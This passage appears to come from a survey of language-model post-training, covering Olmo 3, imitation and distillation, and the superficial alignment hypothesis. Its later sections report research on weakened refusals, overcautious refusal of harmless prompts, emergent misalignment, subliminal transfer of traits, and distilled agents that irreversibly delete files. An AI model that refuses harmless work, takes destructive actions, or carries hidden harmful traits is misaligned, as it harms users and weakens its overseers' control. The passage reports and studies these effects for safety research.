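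The last stage used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers for math, code and precise instructions, and Qwen3 32B scored general chat responses from 0 to 1. The team used a modified version of GRPO without a KL penalty and reports that removing the penalty caused no over-optimization. After the first release, it continued the same training for three more weeks to produce Olmo 3.1. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether models follow unfamiliar constraints.

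| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning (Olmo 3) | After longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Each stage improved the skill it targeted. DPO raised the chat score by nearly ten points, and reinforcement learning then erased that gain while nearly doubling the score for following constraints. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed. On a smaller Olmo model, reinforcement learning led to a higher average score after DPO (74.1) than directly after supervised fine-tuning (71.9), though each figure comes from a single run.

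Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, including about 9 days for all three tuning stages. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. Nine days on the full cluster would cost about $440,000, but tuning did not always use all of it. For example, the three extra weeks for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same rate. These figures exclude the experiments that produced the recipe. Tuning took about a sixth of the schedule, whereas InstructGPT's final training runs needed less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3. One reason is that reasoning models generate long answers during reinforcement learning, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each. The 32-billion-parameter run used 20 machines to generate answers and only 8 to train on them.

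Olmo 3 now competes with K2-V2, another fully open model, which has 70 billion parameters. LLM360 posted an updated version of K2-V2 in January 2026. In the Allen Institute's tests, Olmo 3.1 Think beat K2-V2 on AIME 2025, by 78.1 to 70.3, and on IFBench, but K2-V2 scored higher on MMLU. Much of the work from 2026, such as that on rubrics, changes the source of the reward and keeps the rest of the process.

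### What people still judge

Nobody ranked answers for Olmo 3's training, but people helped choose the finished models. At each stage, staff ran a "vibe test", in which they put a set of questions to the leading candidates and looked for faults that the benchmarks had missed. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they ran reinforcement learning on two candidates, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but seemed better in conversation.

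Human preferences also remain a standard for training and checking AI judges. Xu and colleagues train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and reward both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, used about 109,000 preference pairs, some from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human feedback. Commercial developers also use human judgment more directly, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up reward and its public check of the Model Spec.

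AI judges can also be used to filter human labels. Chen and colleagues had a large Qwen model evaluate every pair and kept only those where it agreed with the recorded preference. This removes careless labels, but also those where people had a good reason to disagree with the model.

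## What a student model learns from a stronger model's answers

By the end of 2023, a small team could get demonstrations, rankings and grades from a stronger model instead of from people. It was harder to tell whether the student model had gained the teacher's abilities. Alpaca had nearly tied text-davinci-003, by 90 preferences to 89, and GPT-4 had given Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's score. If those results measured ability, anyone who could pay for a closed model's answers could soon train an equally capable model. But the judges could also have been rewarding a capable model's style, such as its fluent openings, neat lists and confident tone.

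### Imitating ChatGPT

Researchers call it imitation when the teacher is another company's closed model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested its limits in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord, a messaging service. They then trained three student models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on samples ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

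About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also used tests with known answers: MMLU, the factual questions of Natural Questions, and the programming tasks of HumanEval. But training on the broad mix of conversations improved none of these scores over the untuned base model's, and it lowered some. Adding more conversations didn't help, and the crowdworkers' ratings soon stopped rising too. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

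Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions each student answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

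The targeted examples closed about a third of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and nearly two thirds of the larger one's. Format probably explains some of the difference between the two datasets' results. The test counts only exact matches, and the targeted answers were a few words long, while the conversations trained the students to reply conversationally.

The students copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the student trained on the most data also wrote a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for untuned LLaMA and 83% for ChatGPT when given the same prompt again. In one example, a student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without special knowledge easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed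 the same trends as theirs, so using an AI judge did not solve the problem.

The student models also learned some of ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text than the base models on a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit it, and the amount fell further as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. They had learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT did, although nobody had written refusals for them.

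Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a base model gets its knowledge from its original training, which used about a thousand times as much text as they had for imitation. They also warned that a student trained to repeat facts it doesn't know may learn to guess. OpenAI had noticed the same problem when human trainers taught ChatGPT. In the researchers' view, open developers would gain more from better base models than from more of ChatGPT's answers.

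### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same idea. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is true, a small number of examples should be enough for tuning.

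The researchers chose 1,000 examples and used no teacher model. Three quarters of the examples were popular questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

LIMA is LLaMA 65B tuned on this set. On 300 prompts, crowdworkers rated its answers as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%. LIMA also beat a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

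LIMA was first trained without any conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT graded its responses no higher.

Careful selection may have mattered less than Zhou and colleagues believed. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, a Llama 2 7B trained on these examples won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's data, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so GPT-4's bias toward long answers can't be the main reason for the difference. But with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the long Alpaca answers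 did not beat LIMA's data.

All of these results come from judges' preferences on open-ended prompts, the kind of evidence that had misled people about models trained to imitate ChatGPT. They show how few examples it takes to produce a convincing assistant, but provide little evidence about whether its answers are right.

### Following instructions without instruction tuning

Later evidence supports the part of the hypothesis about instruction following. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers with the instructions deleted. An AI judge preferred this model to a normally tuned one in 43.3% of comparisons, after correction for answer length, where 50% would mean they were equally good. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons with the normally tuned model.

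The base model could evidently already match answers to instructions. Researchers gave it an instruction and compared the probability of the right answer with the probability of an answer to a different instruction. The right answer was more probable 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a tuned model. A base model still doesn't follow the instruction if some other continuation, such as another request, is more probable than either answer.

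Training on a single, narrow task often worked too. A model trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of its comparisons, and it wrote ordinary recipes when asked for them. A model trained on grade-school math problems won 23.7%, but one trained on chess games won 2.1%, no better than the base model. Hewitt and colleagues then adjusted the base model's predictions with three handwritten rules instead of training it. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, penalized repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of its comparisons.

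Developers sometimes mix instruction data into a base model's original training, which would make these results less surprising. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included any. Trained on answers alone, it had a win rate of 43.7%. Prompting can also produce much of the instruction-following behavior, as Askell and colleagues had found with their invented conversations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* likewise reports strong performance from untuned models given only a suitable prompt.

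### Where a thousand examples fall short

The hypothesis is less well supported for tasks with right answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 worked math problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the LIMA-tuned copy scored 14.7% and the math-tuned copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o chose between their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's 84.4% of the time and the math-tuned copy's 0.24%.

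Accuracy also kept rising with more examples, following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The researchers sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake and found that formatting errors had mostly stopped declining after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to decline. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

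Improvement with practice doesn't settle the matter, because the practice could be bringing out an ability that the model already had. The two sides also meant different things by "knowledge" and "ability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to the model's parameters θ

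The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all of which count toward its length. The model compresses any text in the program, so text it predicts well adds little to the length. On this definition, the hypothesis is that with a trained base model, many tasks need only a short program when they would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the GSM8K score to 72.2%. With minimal prompting, none of the base models tested had exceeded 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. For a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, the score kept rising until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model.

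These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Bringing a good base model to a respectable score takes very little information, as Zhou and colleagues expected, but reaching its best score can take far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues observed. After their developers had tuned them, SmolLM3 3B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 performed close to their best with programs of about a kilobyte, though this may be partly because the tuning had included training data for the same tests.

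Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models' internal states before and after tuning as they judged texts. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states that represented the text between the two versions did not change the judgment, so tuning had left much of that representation intact. But tuning had also changed early layers and how the model used the text to answer the question. These changes went beyond format and made a real difference to the quality of the judgment.

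### Answers that include the reasoning

If a teacher model's final answers mostly convey its style, more detailed answers might convey more. Microsoft's Orca, from 2023, was an early attempt at this. *TraceForge* (2026) describes it as learning from larger models' explanations instead of bare answers. The idea became much more important once developers had models that write long reasoning traces, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again.

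In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, trained with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes six student models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples written with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterward. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with only 1,000 traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, were among those who published their methods for assembling this kind of data.

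The table compares models with 32 billion parameters, plus R1 itself. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's ordinary tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
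| s1 | 1,000 Gemini traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 traces from QwQ | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 traces from R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 samples from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 from the model in the first row, so the table compares the same model before and after training. DeepSeek started its two 32-billion-parameter models from the untuned version of Qwen2.5, so the first row is only an approximate baseline for them.

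Training s1 took 7 GPU-hours on H100s, or about $21 at $3 an hour. The researchers started with 59,000 questions, kept those that neither of two Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 across 50 fields, favoring those with long reasoning traces. Training on these gave 50% on AIME, a test of 30 problems, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 questions picked at random. Using all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only one more correct answer than the chosen 1,000. To make the trained model reason for longer, the team had a program add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. The model often then corrected itself, and its AIME score rose to 56.7%.

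One of the AIME problems shows why a student can learn more from a trace than from an answer. Two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last one wins. The second player can force a win for 809 of the stack sizes up to 2,024. A student trained on that number alone would learn to write "809" after this problem, which is no use for any other. In its solution, s1 worked through small stacks, found that the first player loses with 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 counters, and identified these as multiples of five, of which there are 404 up to 2,024, and numbers two above a multiple of five, of which there are 405. Trying small cases and looking for a pattern works on many problems, whereas a fact about one Wikipedia entry rarely helps with the next.

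Writing out the steps also lets a model do more computation, because it does a limited amount for each token and later tokens can build on earlier ones. Small improvements in accuracy per step then compound. If a student gets each step of a ten-step solution right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole solution 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, that becomes about 60%.

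Even traces that end in a wrong answer can be useful. Only 53.6% of s1's traces ended in a correct one. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's unfiltered answers to 920 old AIME problems as training data, and about 15% of those answers were wrong. As with Self-Instruct's faulty examples, the student mainly had to learn how to approach the task.

A student model learns its teacher's habits in some detail. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often models backtracked while solving chemistry problems. Before training, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace. Its teacher, Kimi K3, did so in 10.6% of the training traces, and after training Qwen3-8B did so in 12.6% of its own. Style and ability are harder to separate than they were in 2023, because checking one's work is a matter of style that can also improve the answer.

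### What the base model and the teacher contribute

DeepSeek trained Qwen students of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same 800,000 samples, and their AIME scores rose with size, from 28.9% to 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6%. But a larger student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 70.0%, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialized in math, so they already had a good deal of relevant training.

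The gains can also be narrow. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o got 9.3%. But it scored 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o, and about half as high as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench.

Muennighoff and colleagues think that their thousand traces only activated reasoning the model had learned from its original training data, and they compare this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. One of DeepSeek's experiments supports them. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model came out, so the base model could not have seen such traces. Without a teacher to copy, the model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version.

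A teacher still made a large difference. DeepSeek's earlier attempts at reinforcement learning on general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and at 32 billion the distilled model beat the one without a teacher by 25.6 points. Clay and colleagues' experiments with the movie quotation suggest a likely explanation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, models that had first seen it in supervised training learned it quickly, while models trained to avoid it never did. Traces can similarly help a student produce good solutions that it would almost never find by chance.

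The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 671 and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, and that R1's traces often did little to improve a 3-billion-parameter student. A correct trace is useful only if the student can follow its steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring this by showing the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish it.

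But a weak teacher can fail to improve its student. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two teachers of equal size wrote summaries to train students with under a billion parameters. The reasoning teacher's summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student scored 75.1, almost 19 points more than the untuned model. The other teacher scored 68.8, and its student did no better than the untuned model.

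### How the 2023 verdict stands in 2026

Gudibande and colleagues' warning that style can mislead judges still applies. GPT-4o favored wrong math answers written in a chatty style, a more extreme case than any they reported. Their view of factual knowledge also remains sound. The later work doesn't show that a few thousand general conversations can give a student a stronger model's knowledge, and the SYNTH models, which were trained only on synthetic data, had little knowledge beyond their seed articles.

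"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" was too broadly pessimistic about closing the gap between open and proprietary models. It predicted that this would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or better base models, but 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled s1's score on competition math without changing the base model. The prediction was still partly right, because s1 started from Qwen2.5, a much stronger model than the paper's LLaMA 13B. Reasoning traces are also more like the paper's 6,000 targeted questions than its broad mix of chats, and narrow imitation had already worked in 2023.

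What a student learns remains narrow. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter reasoning students as agents, which have to use tools and act over many steps. DeepSeek's student averaged 0.5%, and OpenThinker3-7B, from the OpenThoughts project, averaged 0.6%. Several 32-billion-parameter models that developers had trained for software work averaged between 20% and 35%. Their larger size accounts for some of the gap, but strong math reasoning clearly did not make the small students competent agents.

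Gudibande and colleagues also expected the teacher's abilities to set a rough upper limit for the student. That is true if the student only copies, but developers can train it further with verifiable rewards, which need no teacher. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists several models trained this way. Further reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student from 28.9% to 43.1%, and that of its 32-billion-parameter student from 72.6% to 79.7%, almost exactly R1's own score. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation a moderate concern for companies with a large lead. That lead is now easier to close for skills that a program can check, which is one reason governments as well as companies now argue over distillation.

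## What happens to safe behavior in cheaply tuned models

The student models that imitated ChatGPT picked up some of its caution because their training data included its refusals. Most cheap tuning data contains few or no refusals. Its effect on safety depends on the starting model and on who wrote the examples. A base model tuned only to be helpful never learns to refuse. A chat model that already refuses harmful requests can stop refusing them after further training on harmless data. A student model can also pick up unwanted traits from its teacher, even through data that shows no sign of them.

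### Models that never learned to refuse

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to research partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures for it. Their public demo used a filter to block text that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful. It also watermarked Alpaca's output with a statistical pattern in the wording, so that others could recognize it with some probability. These safeguards covered only the demo, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid both by training their own model.

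In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how cheaply tuned models respond to malicious requests. They tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 of Alpaca's examples and found that 44 of its first 50 answers to a set of malicious instructions were unsafe. When asked whether it held a hateful opinion, the model generally said no, but it would still write an argument for that opinion when told to.

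The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the training data. They started with questions that people had written to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000, roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, reduced it substantially. The models remained about as capable, with win rates against text-davinci-003 between 30% and 34% regardless of how many safety examples were added.

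Models trained on examples of refusing harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples of refusing harmful instructions. The models had apparently learned partly from the form of a request, not just its purpose.

Too many safety examples made the model overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests containing alarming words, so the model learned to react to the words themselves.

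The 50 prompts came from an early version of XSTest, which Bocconi University says Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted. Large developers had the same problem. Meta's Llama 2 refused 14% of XSTest's safe prompts even without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Released chat models already refuse many harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) examined how well those refusals survive further training. They trained small chat models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on the Dolly data, a set of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers written by Databricks employees. Half of the training loss measured how well each model reproduced the written answers, and the other half measured how closely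 it matched the next-token probabilities of a larger model from the same family.

The researchers then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

| Test set | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12.2 → 39.8 | 11.6 → 19.6 | 17.7 → 30.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 26.7 → 30.9 | 16.0 → 51.4 | 36.3 → 41.0 |
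| JailbreakBench | 7.3 → 8.8 | 1.5 → 6.5 | 2.8 → 11.0 |
| AdvBench | 3.0 → 5.0 | 0 → 4.0 | 0 → 5.9 |

Every figure rose, but by very different amounts. A developer who tested the Llama model only on AdvBench and JailbreakBench would have seen increases of about two points and missed the much larger increase on HarmBench.

The models in the table trained on text with the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers from the training text, compliance was lower on every test. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, compliance was 19.2% instead of 51.4%. The models also gained less from the training. Llama's average overlap with reference answers on ordinary tasks rose from 19.8 to 24.8 without the markers and to 29.0 with them.

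The researchers suspect that a chat model's refusals depend partly on these markers. If so, training on thousands of harmless examples in the same format teaches the model simply to answer whenever the assistant's turn begins. Measurements of how each model internally separates harmful prompts from harmless ones support this. On a similarity score where 1 means no change from before training, models trained with the markers scored between 0.53 and 0.75, while those trained without them scored 0.97 or higher.

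But this explanation does not fit all the results. Llama's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose to 29.8% even without any markers. Compliance was 13.4% when only the student's text had markers and 11.4% when only the teacher's did, so in both cases the model lost almost none of its safe behavior.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found a larger loss of safe behavior in medicine. They trained a Llama 3 8B student on harmless answers from the medical model Meditron-7B, then tested it on 50 handwritten prompts about topics such as drug misuse and fake treatments. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, the teacher to 33 and the untuned base model to 23.

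With only 50 prompts, each of these rates has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. The student was clearly less safe than the base model, but the gap between student and teacher is less certain. The teacher itself failed on two thirds of the prompts. The student may have failed more often than the base model partly because it had gained the ability to answer medical questions.

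Safe behavior can also get worse in ways that a compliance rate does not measure. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models made from them in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* On one set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the models distilled from stronger reasoning models.

Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces had a different combination of problems, becoming both more toxic and less willing to answer. Their average toxicity score rose from 17.7 to 41.9 out of 100, and it was nearly as high when their instructions prohibited toxic text. They also refused 83% of short, harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, compared with 0.5% before. Models trained by reinforcement learning had a smaller rise in toxicity but the largest increase in stereotyping. Developers usually train and test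 reasoning models for correct answers, so they can easily miss such changes.

### Narrow flaws and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several chat models on conversations in which the assistant supplied insecure code. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in code.

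Betley and colleagues also tuned models on secure code and on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither dataset caused the effect, so the flaws in the code cannot explain it alone. The models probably learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people unsafe code without telling them. A reviewer who saw only the code could not tell the damaging dataset from the educational one.

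### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

An expert could find the flaw in the insecure code, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data appears to have nothing to do with the trait the model acquires. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a teacher model gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any output that contains anything else. A student model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may now respond, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

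One proposed explanation is that a model cannot change its predictions independently. The prompt about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When training makes those numbers more probable in the student, it also makes some unrelated words more probable, including "cat". Another group found that the effect disappears if training skips the numbers on which the teacher and student would have predicted differently.

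Nief and colleagues tested when the effect occurs by training Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on 10,000 examples at a time. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share was 21% at LoRA rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rank sets how many parameters training can adjust. When they trained all of the model's parameters, the effect disappeared.

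The transfer also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50% of the time had the same system prompt as in training, which introduced it as Qwen. With no system prompt, it mentioned them 13% of the time. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at any rank, and the researchers found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but this is only partly reassuring because cheaply tuned models are usually made with LoRA or its variants. A company that gives its chatbot a fixed system prompt and tunes it with that prompt in place also creates the conditions in which the effect was strongest. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer in OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, whose methods OpenAI does not disclose.

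### How much of a teacher's fault reaches the student

A fondness for wolves is harmless, but a willingness to help with crimes is not. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two chat models to varying degrees and used these models as teachers. The teachers answered only harmless prompts. Each student started as an unaltered copy of the same chat model and trained on those answers with QLoRA. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then calculated how much of the teacher's lost safety had reached the student:

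transfer ratio = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

Compliance is the percentage of 100 harmful test requests that a model answered unsafely. For example, the original Qwen2.5 7B complied with 4% of the requests, and its most weakened version complied with 92%. The control student complied with 6%, and the student of the weakened teacher complied with 60%. The transfer ratio is therefore (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

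| Teacher | Teacher's compliance | Student's compliance | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Qwen students became less safe with each step of damage to the teacher, while the Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly everything. König and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training was stronger, but they did not test this, or whether disturbing the teacher in some unrelated way would have had a similar effect. The teacher and student were always versions of the same model, and earlier work suggests that subliminal learning works best in that case.

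### Agents that learned to delete

An agent that inherits a preference from its teacher model can do damage directly, because it acts through tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher that tended to delete files and accounts even when a reversible action, such as archiving, would do. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks such as generating reports. They removed every plan that used a deletion tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a student model on the rest.

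On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the teacher's style rather than its preference. The teacher wrote short plans that committed to a single action, and any agent that copies this style acts sooner. To measure the effect of style, Dang and colleagues trained another student on data from a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. That student chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time.

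The difference persisted in a simulated environment where the agents could investigate before acting and their commands took effect. The student of the deletion-prone teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs of the same experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% on the ambiguous tasks. In a more realistic test with real shell commands and a different bad habit, the student showed the habit first in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be chance. The students usually obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited deletion. Still, preferences transferred in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and to some extent from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student.

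### What inspecting the data can and cannot do

Dang and colleagues added a second check in case the keyword filter had missed something. An AI auditor read every remaining plan, flagged any hint of deletion, and removed 1 plan out of 1,200. Students trained on the audited data were destructive 41.8% of the time on average, so the audit did not reduce the effect.

The researchers could not determine how the preference transferred. The filter itself may have helped to transfer it. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers', so the mix of tasks that remained may have reflected the teacher's preference. A reviewer who checks one plan at a time cannot see a pattern like that. But with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the preference still transferred, so selection cannot be the whole explanation.

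Inspecting a dataset can still reveal insecure code, dangerous instructions and other visible faults, but a clean dataset is weak evidence that the resulting model will be safe. Training on requests and answers that had nothing wrong with them made Budathoki and colleagues' models refuse less often, so no filter could have found the cause. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, and recording which model a student learned from. A developer who downloads a public dataset often cannot test the teacher, but can always test the student before and after training. Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest using several test sets to do so.

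### Safety data from the student itself

Adding a few hundred safety examples to the tuning data is the simplest remedy, and its main drawback is unnecessary refusals. Training a reasoning model on refusals written by a different model can also interfere with the way it reasons. To avoid this, *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) had each model write its own safety data. Each harmful prompt came with a note telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A separate safety model discarded unsafe responses, and the original model then trained on the rest, with the note removed, and on its own answers to harmless prompts.

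The mathematical argument for this method uses the KL divergence, which also measures drift in RLHF. Let p be the distribution of the model's original answers, a the share of them that the safety filter accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted answers. For any distribution r that contains only acceptable answers:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

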